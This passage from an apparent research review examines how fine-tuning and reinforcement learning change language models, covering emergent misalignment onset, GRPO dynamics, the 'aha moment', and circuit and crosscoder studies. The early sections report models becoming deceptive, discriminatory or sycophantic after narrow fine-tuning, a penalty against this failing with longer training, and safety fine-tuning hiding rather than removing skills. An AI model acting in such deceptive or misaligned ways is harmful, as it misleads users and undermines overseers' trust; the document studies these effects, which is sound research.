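*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a more gradual relationship between training loss and misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and compared each model's loss on the narrow data with the harmlessness of its answers to unrelated questions. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in step with the fall in the logarithm of the loss.

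They also looked for a way to teach the narrow task without causing broad misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 updates under many learning-rate schedules, including warm-ups of 5, 30 and 80 updates and schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Then they looked for any run that had both lower loss and better alignment than another. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was nearly 16 points out of 100 when measured with 24 test questions, but only about 2 points with all 320 questions in the set. The apparent exceptions were mostly noise, and the loss largely determined how misaligned the model became. Noise may also affect studies that use only eight questions to date the onset of misalignment.

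This result and Schreiber and Goldstein's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose misalignment grows by the same amount each time the loss falls tenfold. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the probability of the correct token from 61% to 95%, so the model learns most of the skill then. A further fall to 0.005 raises that probability only to 99.5%, but adds just as much misalignment. Real losses rarely fall so far, but the example shows how a test of the skill can level off while the loss and the misalignment keep changing. Misalignment would then appear to start after the model had learned the task, although it had been growing all along.

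Misalignment also returned with longer training in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests whether penalizing a small set of internal features prevents it. The researchers adjusted the learning rate so that one pass through the data moved the weights about as much as in their shorter runs. The penalty worked for that first pass but eventually failed when training continued. This suggests that the model can become misaligned through other mechanisms if training goes on long enough, although the extra passes also repeated the same examples.

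### One rate or eight behaviours

These studies all measure misalignment with one or two overall scores, which can hide changes in particular behaviours. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They tested eight open models on 3,202 items before and after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. For each behaviour, they calculated how far the model had moved from its original rate towards the worst possible rate, where 0 means no change and 1 means it reached that worst rate.

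Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. Some pairs of fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair of this kind, the models' scores differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times what random variation in the test items would produce.

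The overall rate did track the average size of the change fairly well, but it could give the wrong time for the onset of misalignment. If deception rises early in a run and abusive answers appear late, a test that mainly detects abuse will put the onset too late. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once and tested only the finished version, so their results can't show whether the eight behaviours change at different times.

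Domingues and colleagues also saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how misaligned it became. Ministral-3-14B, one of their smaller models, was the most affected. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with correlations of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The difference may come partly from the training data, because insecure code has little effect on small models while bad advice has a strong one. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ordinary benchmarks after fine-tuning, and Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be a loss of competence.

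### Which conditions the onset meets

DeepSeek-V3.1 comes closest to showing a developmental stage. Misalignment starts at the same point in its sentence completions in both seeds. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, first worsened significantly close to that point, after update 12 in one seed and update 8 in the other. The run makes a single pass through one kind of data, so neither repeated examples nor a change of dataset can explain the timing. A learning-rate warm-up could still affect the timing, because even a short one would overlap with the first 8 updates.

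The third condition, a change in internal structure, is missing. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't examine their model's internals. Turner and colleagues did, but the only attempt covered here to repeat their result found a turn in the adapter without a matching change in behaviour. The evidence for a change in behaviour at a known point in training and the evidence for an internal turn therefore come from different models, trained on different data.

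The other models' results varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B became misaligned after update 24 in one seed and update 12 in the other. In the second run, its TruthfulQA score didn't worsen significantly until after update 36. Three of the five affected models became misaligned in only one seed.

One experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would take a model that reliably becomes misaligned and fine-tune it with a rank-1 adapter, using several seeds, two or three warm-up lengths, and harmful and harmless answers of equal length. At every update, they would record the adapter's direction, the loss, and the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, grouped by behaviour. Log-probabilities don't depend on a judge's threshold or on sampling noise. If they rise smoothly as the loss falls, the sudden onset comes from the scoring. If they start rising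 faster when the adapter's direction rotates, in every seed and at every warm-up length, then Turner and colleagues were right about the phase transition, at least for rank-1 adapters. Full fine-tuning would need its own test because it can spread the same change over many directions.

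## How reinforcement learning runs unfold

Unlike SFT and DPO, RL trains a model on its own answers, so every update changes the data for the next one. This feedback alone can keep the reward flat for a long time and then make it climb quickly, a pattern that is easy to mistake for a developmental stage.

### What one update does

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them and raises the probability of the better ones. It weights each answer by its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Right answers usually score 1 and wrong ones 0. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

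If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens in at least 92% of groups when the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, but in fewer than 1% of groups when it answers correctly half the time. The training data therefore become more useful as the model improves.

### A model with two answers

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and p is the probability of the rewarded answer. Suppose also that the two logits are themselves the weights. The average reward is p, and gradient ascent on it raises the rewarded answer's logit at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers the other's at the same rate. The probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap between the logits grows, which gives

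dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p appears because the model samples the rewarded answer only a fraction p of the time. SFT shows the model the right answer at every update, so its equation, dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)², lacks this factor. The table gives the time each method needs. Its last column adds GRPO's division by the standard deviation, assuming very large groups.

| Change in p | RL | SFT | RL with GRPO's division |
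|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 47.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 6.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% to 90% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 47.4 | 46.2 | 7.2 |

Plain RL takes about 54 units to go from 1% to 50%, and about 47 of those are spent below 10%. SFT makes the same gain in 2.8 units. GRPO's division shortens the slow early phase because it gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. It helps less with groups of eight, since most groups contain no right answer early on.

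This model has no features that could change, so an S-shaped reward curve needs no new mechanism.

### Reward curves in real runs

The wait depends heavily on the starting probability. With plain RL, a prompt that starts at 10% reaches 50% after 6.6 units, one that starts at 5% after 12.4, and one that starts at 0.1% after about 506. As with new facts in SFT, the jumps on different prompts come at different times, so the average reward can rise steadily. The reward curves Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3 do rise steadily, but an average can't show whether the model learned individual prompts gradually or suddenly.

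Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, report figures for a run with both shapes. A 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 learned Kuhn poker, a three-card game, by playing against itself. The researchers measured its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

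| Share of the run completed | Poker win rate | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 13% | 56% |
| 30% | 27% | 61% |
| 40% | 43% | 64% |
| 60% | 52% | 68% |
| 80% | 61% | 73% |
| 100% | 65% | 77% |

The win rate follows an S-curve, rising fastest between 30% and 40% of the way through the run. Mathematics improved fastest at the start, so the S-curve describes one skill, not a stage in the whole model's development. Random legal moves should win far more than 3% of games this simple, so the model may have lost many early games by making invalid moves. If so, part of the sudden gain came from learning the format.

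Delayed jumps in reward also occur in RL on synthetic tasks, and a later section asks whether new procedures cause them.

### Whether runs have two phases

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes RL runs as having two phases. At first, answers get shorter and the model quickly learns separate skills. Later, answers get longer and the model slowly learns to link the skills into plans. The survey draws this account from two studies published in 2025.

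One of them, *How LLMs Learn to Reason*, treats reasoning as a network of concepts, and *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) models GRPO similarly. A solution is a path through the network, and training changes how likely the model is to take each branch at points where several next tokens compete. Because a path succeeds only if every branch is correct, steady gains on the separate skills can look like a sudden gain in planning, just as steady per-token gains can make exact-match scores jump.

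The survey's other source is *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Wang, Xu and colleagues analysed eight models. They collected short phrases that appear in many successful solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and counted the tokens in them as planning. They counted all other tokens, including arithmetic and formatting, as execution. Early in training, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. The variety of planning phrases also grew, along with accuracy and answer length.

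Wang and colleagues say that the two phases overlap and that the boundary between them is hard to find. The variety of planning phrases rose steadily in the Qwen models and turned upwards partway through the run only in Llama. Two of the stronger models had a short early phase or none. Rising confidence that levels off doesn't establish a phase either, because exponential decay towards a plateau has the same shape. These measurements also describe the models' outputs, so they don't show a change in internal structure, which is the third condition for a developmental stage.

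A model can still learn one kind of answer well before another. Hu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which RL first strengthens high-reward tokens that the model already samples often. The best token stays rare until the model has sampled it enough. The two-answer model has the same delay. If the usual answer earns 0.5 instead of 0, the better answer takes 108 units of time to go from 1% to 50%, twice as long as before.

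The evidence on answer length is weaker because length also responds to the training settings. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that first learned to fit its reasoning into 8,000 tokens. Its problem-solving got worse, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 updates. The developers then raised the limit to 16,000, and within 500 updates the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 55% to 62%. Answers shortened and then lengthened, as in the two-phase account, but the developers had scheduled the change in the limit.

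*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that answers tend to get longer when the training problems are extremely hard and shorter when the model can sometimes solve them. Since a model solves more problems as it improves, the paper predicts that answers will eventually get shorter, the reverse of the order in the survey.

GRPO can also lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. In the example with two right answers out of eight, each token in a wrong answer of 1,600 tokens gets a quarter of the push it would get in a wrong answer of 400. When the researchers removed both this division and the one by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting progressively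 longer.

The two-phase pattern isn't universal. *Re²* (2026) reports that answers grew steadily longer with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and attributes this to more self-reflection, error correction and switching between strategies.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the developers reported that the model's answers grew longer and more accurate during training. They also described an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had written. If RL had created this ability at an identifiable point, its appearance would be a strong candidate for a developmental stage.

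Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found that it already reconsidered its work before any RL, writing "Wait, I'm overthinking" in one answer. R1-Zero did this more often, but answers with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports that reflection appeared at the very start of training in some attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, so reflection alone can't define an "aha moment". In another RL run, *SRPO* (2025) found little checking or backtracking at first, then a gradual increase.

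The most direct evidence about where the habit comes from is in *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which counted how often open models wrote "wait" while solving mathematics problems. In 18 RL runs that started from base models that hardly used the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 finished models still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't take its place.

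Olmo 3 7B began using the word regularly during midtraining, where the data included worked reasoning. Its rate rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining to 4.03 after midtraining. During the RL-Zero run on mathematics, the rate climbed from 4.9 to 17.0 at update 1,900, then fell to 12.4 by the end. RL therefore made an existing behavior more frequent, but this depends on the recipe. A different GRPO recipe that started from the same base model, with no penalty for moving away from it, didn't have this effect.

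More frequent use of "wait" doesn't always mean better checking. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" or a similar word within two sentences. After RL-Zero, Olmo 3 was better at distinguishing solutions with mistakes from correct ones, but it was also more inclined to use such words in general.

The exception was a run in which a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights went from almost never writing "wait" to writing it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. They report only the part of training in which the word appeared, and each series of open checkpoints comes from a single run, so their results can't show whether the increase happens at the same point in every run. The results do show that a model can improve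 greatly through RL without an "aha moment" of this kind.

### One direction in the weights

Cai and colleagues looked for regularity in the weights instead of the answers. They subtracted each weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix after RL and split the difference into rank-1 parts, each of which adds one direction to the matrix's output, as a rank-1 adapter does. For each matrix, they kept only the largest part, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the base model.

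After RL with DAPO, the largest part of the weight change accounted for about 19% of the change's size, so it was enlarged roughly fivefold. That was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500. The same procedure recovered 62% of the trained model's accuracy after DPO and 2.5% after SFT. SFT had also changed the weights about a thousand times as much as DAPO, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how far the weights moved.

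They also report that this direction moves in a nearly straight line during training. Their method, AlphaRL, uses this to skip part of a run. For each weight matrix, it records the largest part at several early checkpoints and fits a line relating that part to accuracy on MATH-500. It then extends the line to the target accuracy and adds the predicted change to the base model. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO.

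| Share of the run completed | Ordinary checkpoint | With AlphaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.5 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| 20% | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| 30% | 44.6 | 50.2 |
| 40% | 46.3 | 53.3 |
| 100% | 53.4 | Not used |

AlphaRL nearly matched the finished model after 40% of the run, which is the basis for the claimed 2.5-fold speed-up. With GRPO and another RL algorithm, RLOO, it reached about 96% of the finished model's score. However, the fit uses accuracy relative to a fully trained model. If this means the finished run's own score, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the method needs a score that isn't available at the 40% mark. The fit also uses MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks.

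The successful extrapolation is better evidence of a predictable path than the statistical fit. Cai and colleagues report an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit, from regressing accuracy on the direction's thousands of entries. But a regression with that many inputs can fit almost anything. If the direction at each of 20 checkpoints were an unrelated random vector with 4,096 entries, the same procedure would still give an R² of about 0.995. A better control for AlphaRL would enlarge the early change by a constant factor, to see how much the fitted line adds.

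### Why a straight path doesn't prove the kernel regime

A straight path through weight space does not show that a model is in the kernel regime, which concerns how the model's outputs depend on its weights. For example, when the two-weight model f = ab starts from small, equal weights, the weights move in a straight line, but the model leaves the kernel regime and learns features, and its loss follows an S-curve, with a plateau before the drop.

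A curved path does not rule out the kernel regime either. Even with a fixed kernel, the weights first move in the direction that removes the fastest-decaying pattern of errors, and later turn towards the direction that removes a slower-decaying one.

AlphaRL's line also relates the weights to accuracy, not time. A model could stay near the start of the line for most of a run and then cover the rest in a few updates, and the fit would look the same. A predictable direction is therefore compatible with both developmental stages and smooth learning.

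### Why RL makes models more confident

In Tomihari's eNTK explanation for the loss of diversity, rewarding a token in one context makes it more likely in others. The explanation also predicts that RL makes models more confident, because a model mostly samples tokens it already gives high probability, and a positive reward raises that probability further.

Tomihari tested this on Pythia-2.8B, first with SFT and then with GRPO, with rewards from a model of human preferences. The entropy of the first token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell during every pass through the data. In a separate test, average entropy was 1.5 after one pass over high-reward examples and 2.4 after one pass over low-reward examples. When Tomihari sampled more answers from each model and kept only the best, the SFT model closed part of the gap with the RL model. RL therefore improved the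 model partly by raising the probability of good answers that the SFT model could already produce.

RL can make a model less confident during part of a run. In the two-answer model, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 as p goes from 1% to 50%, then falls. Confidence rises from the start if the model already favours answers that score well, which is more likely after SFT. GRPO also assigns negative advantages to below-average answers, which by Tomihari's argument makes their tokens less likely in other contexts. The net effect depends on which tokens separate the better answers from the worse ones.

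Tomihari also trained only the output layer for one pass before training the whole model. The reward barely changed during that pass but then rose faster than in ordinary RL across three runs. The final-layer vectors changed about as much as in ordinary RL, so the faster learning didn't come from keeping the model's features fixed.

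## Whether fine-tuning builds new circuits and features

RL made Olmo 3 write "wait" far more often, but the model had already learned to do so in midtraining. Fine-tuning's effect on a model's internal parts raises a similar question, which is whether it builds new circuits and features or changes how the model uses existing ones. This matters because a developmental stage requires a change in internal structure. Researchers usually look for such a change by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. Their answers differ, partly because they use "new" for different kinds of change.

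### What would count as new

Fine-tuning keeps all of the base model's components, including its layers and attention heads, and changes only their weights. That leaves three kinds of change, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Kind of change | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The same components do the same job more strongly | The base model's circuit, with no additions, explains the fine-tuned model's improvement |
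| Rewiring | Existing components or features feed into parts they didn't feed into before | A feature present in both models affects the answers of only one |
| New feature | The activations carry information that the base model never represented | Nothing in the base model's activations, on any text, carries that information |

Rewiring is the most likely of the three to happen suddenly, because one part of the network has to send information and another has to read it, and neither change helps much without the other. The two-weight model follows an S-curve for the same reason. Reweighting, by contrast, can happen gradually with each update.

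But fine-tuning that only reweights existing components can still leave the kernel regime. The two-weight model never gains a part or a connection, yet it leaves the kernel regime when it starts from small weights. So finding only old components in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the fine-tuning stayed in the kernel regime.

### How researchers find a circuit

A prompt can list the contents of seven boxes and end with an unfinished sentence about one of them: "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Path patching identifies the attention heads responsible for this answer.

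1. Run the model on the prompt and record the probability of "apple".
2. Run it on a scrambled prompt, with other boxes and objects, and store what every head produces.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace what one head sends to another head, or to the output, with the stored value from the scrambled run. If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the path's score is (0.2 − 0.8)/0.8 = −0.75, so the path matters.
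4. Keep the paths with the most negative scores. Start with the heads that feed the output and work backwards to the heads that feed those.

To check a circuit, researchers replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measure the remaining accuracy. The circuit's faithfulness is this accuracy divided by the whole model's.

Patching also works between two models. Researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copy a head's output from the fine-tuned model into the same head of the base model. If the base model's answers improve, that output carries some of what the model learned in fine-tuning, in a form the base model can already use.

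### The early evidence for reuse

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used both techniques on the box task. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Meta's early Llama-7B model and tested the same heads in three existing models fine-tuned from it. Guessing at random among the seven boxes would score 14%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only Llama's circuit |
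|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Not fine-tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations that users shared | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Llama's circuit recovers 88–97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The circuit therefore still works inside those models.

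The heads also keep the same functions after fine-tuning. Two groups find the position of the right object in the list and pass it to the end of the prompt, where a third group uses it to look back and fetch the object's name. A fourth group seems to collect information about how the list is laid out. When the researchers copied the first two groups' outputs from a prompt whose answer was the third object into another prompt, the model named the third object in that prompt's list instead of the one it had been asked about. This is evidence that these groups carry a position. The same test gave similar results in all four models.

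I would put less weight on the 88–97% figure than on the improvement that the original circuit doesn't explain. Goat scores 16 points higher than Llama, and the original circuit in Goat accounts for only 7 of those points. In FLoat, it accounts for 6 of 16. The rest depends on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more. The extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

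These extra heads may not have learned anything new. The search has no natural cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues dropped heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance. A head that added 0.9% in Llama and 1.1% in Goat would be counted as part of the circuit only in Goat, even if it did the same thing in both models.

Replacing the outputs of Llama's heads that fetch the object's name with those from Goat or FLoat raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' level. Doing the same for the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. Llama could use both sets of outputs without any adjustment, so fine-tuning had kept the base model's way of encoding the information. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create new features, at least for this task.

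The study covers one task, which the base model already did fairly well, and examines only attention heads. It counts all the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as part of the circuit, so a change inside them wouldn't alter the reported circuit.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small models whose skills they had chosen. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer to count how often a letter, nearly always a, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b, sometimes using only strings in which b appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

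Fine-tuning apparently left the model's original skill intact and added a small change around it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a and damaged its ability to count b. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from the activations, could also still recover the count of a.

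The other test was to fine-tune the model to count a again. When pretraining had included plenty of practice on b, the model relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 updates. When it had included almost none, relearning took about 3,000 updates, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to count a. The second result is weaker evidence that the skill had stayed intact, because relearning took only about a third fewer updates than learning from scratch.

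A similar experiment used models that write children's stories, which were fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. One put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. When both were then trained to write twists, the first reached 56% after 30 updates and the second 31%. After 300 updates the rates were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 the second model had caught up. Fine-tuning had hidden the skill without deleting it, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fine-tuning to remove dangerous abilities.

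The learning rate also mattered in transformers compiled directly from a program. A low rate left the attention patterns unchanged. A rate ten times higher changed them, but only when the old skill offered no shortcut on the fine-tuning data. Evidence from these models therefore suggests that fine-tuning reuses an old skill when one is available and the updates are small, two conditions that the experiments set by design.

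### When the base model can't do the task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier circuit studies had used tasks the base model already did well. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem that base models score poorly on, such as addition, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and looked for a circuit at the start and at each of ten checkpoints.

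Patching every connection in turn would take too long, so they estimated each one's effect. They multiplied the difference between its activations on a clean and an altered prompt by the gradient of the loss, which they averaged over five points between the two prompts. They kept the top 5% of connections.

The components in the circuit mostly stayed the same. Relative to their initial numbers, the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did, so fine-tuning appears to have rewired the circuit. Most of the added components were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

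Noise in the scores would also change more connections than components, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. If each component has four connections in the circuit, and each connection drops out independently with probability 0.3, the circuit loses about 30% of its connections but less than 1% of its components. Wang and colleagues found that their circuits were much more stable when they altered the problems than circuits in a network with random weights. A stronger control would be to rerun the search on one checkpoint with a second sample of problems and count how many connections change.

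It is also unclear what a circuit means in a model that gets the answers wrong. Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and the base model's circuits did so at a rate of at least 77%. Because that behaviour was failing at the task, one would expect to find different connections after fine-tuning if the model had stopped failing.

Giving a larger LoRA rank to the layers where connections had changed most raised performance by 2.46% on average over ordinary LoRA with a similar number of weights, which is some practical evidence that the changes are real.

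The timing of the changes is the most useful evidence about developmental stages. The number of changes between consecutive checkpoints fell steadily as accuracy improved, whereas a sudden reorganization partway through would have produced a peak. An abrupt reorganization could still have happened within the first interval, where most of the changes occurred.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

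A circuit explains one task. A crosscoder compares what two models represent across all kinds of text. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and rebuilds them from a shared list of features:

base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(base), chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(chat).

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active on this text. It is the same for both models, but each model has its own vector dⱼ for the feature. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active at a time. If a feature's vector is long for the chat model and close to zero for the base model, the feature looks new.

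Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. They called a feature chat-only if its vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as its vector for the chat model. With the original kind of crosscoder, they found 3,176 chat-only features out of 73,728, but most of these were not new.

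The trouble comes from the L1 penalty that crosscoder uses to keep features sparse. For each feature, the penalty is its activation times the sum of its two vectors' lengths. This can go wrong in two ways.

The first is that a weak vector can shrink to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimizes half the squared error plus 0.3 times each vector's length. The best length for the chat vector is 0.7. The best length for the base vector is zero, because any greater length would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error term. The concept then appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

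The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. If both vectors have length 1, the penalty on a shared feature with activation f is f × (1 + 1) = 2f. The penalty on each copy is f, which also totals 2f, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version.

A different rule, BatchTopK, avoids both problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of features active on average. Nothing then pushes a useful vector to zero, and splitting a shared feature uses two of the active places instead of one.

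### How many features survive the correction

Minder and colleagues checked which features were really chat-only by measuring how strongly each feature's chat vector was present in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. If a concept is present in the base model at full strength on 30 of the 100 texts where the feature is active, the ratio is about 0.3. The table counts a supposedly chat-only feature as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

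| Models compared | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

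For Gemma's chat training, 133 of the 134 features survive, but the number depends on the cut-off. If a feature counts as new when its ratio is below 0.2, the BatchTopK crosscoder finds 301 in Gemma and the L1 crosscoder finds 13. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 gives 2,035 and 982, but a feature that is still half as strong in the base model is hardly new. Under either strict count, new features make up less than half a percent of the list.

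The surviving features are easy to interpret. Some respond to different reasons for refusing a request, one to users who state something false, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. When the researchers strengthened a feature for harmful requests, the chat model first refused to explain how to make cheese, then explained it. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Representing information at these markers is of little use to a base model, so a feature can look new because it appears in text that is new to the model.

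A few features can still have a large effect. The researchers took the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first few words of a response, the more chat-specific half of these features closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did, so a count of features leaves out much of what changed.

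Even a surviving feature may not be new in the sense defined above. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features pointed in nearly the same direction, and about 60% of the pairs were mainly active on different texts. The two models seem to encode the same concept in the same way but use it on different texts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that has started to respond to different text.

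BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards features shared by both models. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a feature that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that this makes ordinary crosscoders miss the changes from narrow fine-tuning, which are small and rare but can have large effects on behaviour. Their version reserves most of its features for differences between the models and adds a loss for predicting those differences. They report finding features that control the trained behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. The zeros in the last two rows of the table may therefore mean only that the changes were too small for BatchTopK to pick up.

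Kassem and colleagues also strengthen the features they find in the base model to test whether it could already produce the behaviour. They cite earlier evidence that the directions controlling emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only makes them reliably active. If so, the sudden onset of misalignment would be a change in when the model uses an existing feature.

### Whether reasoning models grow new parts

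*Thinking Sparks* (2025) makes the boldest claim for new structure in reasoning models. It compares circuits before and after post-training and reports specialized attention heads that appear only afterwards. SFT adds these heads cumulatively, while under GRPO a few heads at a time enter the circuit and some leave again as the reward fluctuates.

Post-training adds no heads, so an emergent head is an existing one that has entered the circuit, and the cut-off problem from the box task applies again. A head that enters and leaves the circuit as the reward changes could be gaining and losing a function, or its measured importance could just be staying close to the cut-off. Copying the head's output into the base model, as Prakash and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two.

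Two other studies from 2025 found that base models already contain much of what reasoning models use. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, and identified a direction in the activations of base Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this direction to a reasoning model built from Llama made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model didn't. The direction existed before reasoning training, which connected it to backtracking. This is the clearest example of rewiring in the work covered here.

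*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* used a reasoning model to decide which kind of reasoning step should come next, then pushed the base model's activations in the matching direction. Without changing the base model's weights, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models while steering only about 12% of tokens. On this account, training mostly teaches the model when to use steps it can already take.

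Steering is limited evidence because it can work even if the base model would never produce the steered activation by itself. It shows only that the later layers can respond to that activation. The crosscoder result for the Qwen reasoning model also suggests that training reuses existing features, since extra RL added none that BatchTopK classified as new, but that model had already learned to reason before the RL began.

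### What a model represents and what it uses

The backtracking result suggests measuring separately whether a model holds information and whether its answers use it. Two studies from 2026, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* and *Represented but misread*, make this distinction. In the first, SFT cut OLMo 2 7B's failures on the recall test described earlier from 194 to 58 out of 400, while the accuracy of a probe trained to read the right answer from the activations rose from 0.787 to 0.953.

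The base model evidently contained information it didn't use. It answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, and the probe got 78.7% right. If both figures come from the same questions, the probe must have been right and the model wrong on at least 27% of them, more than half of the model's failures. Training the model to use that information could have fixed those.

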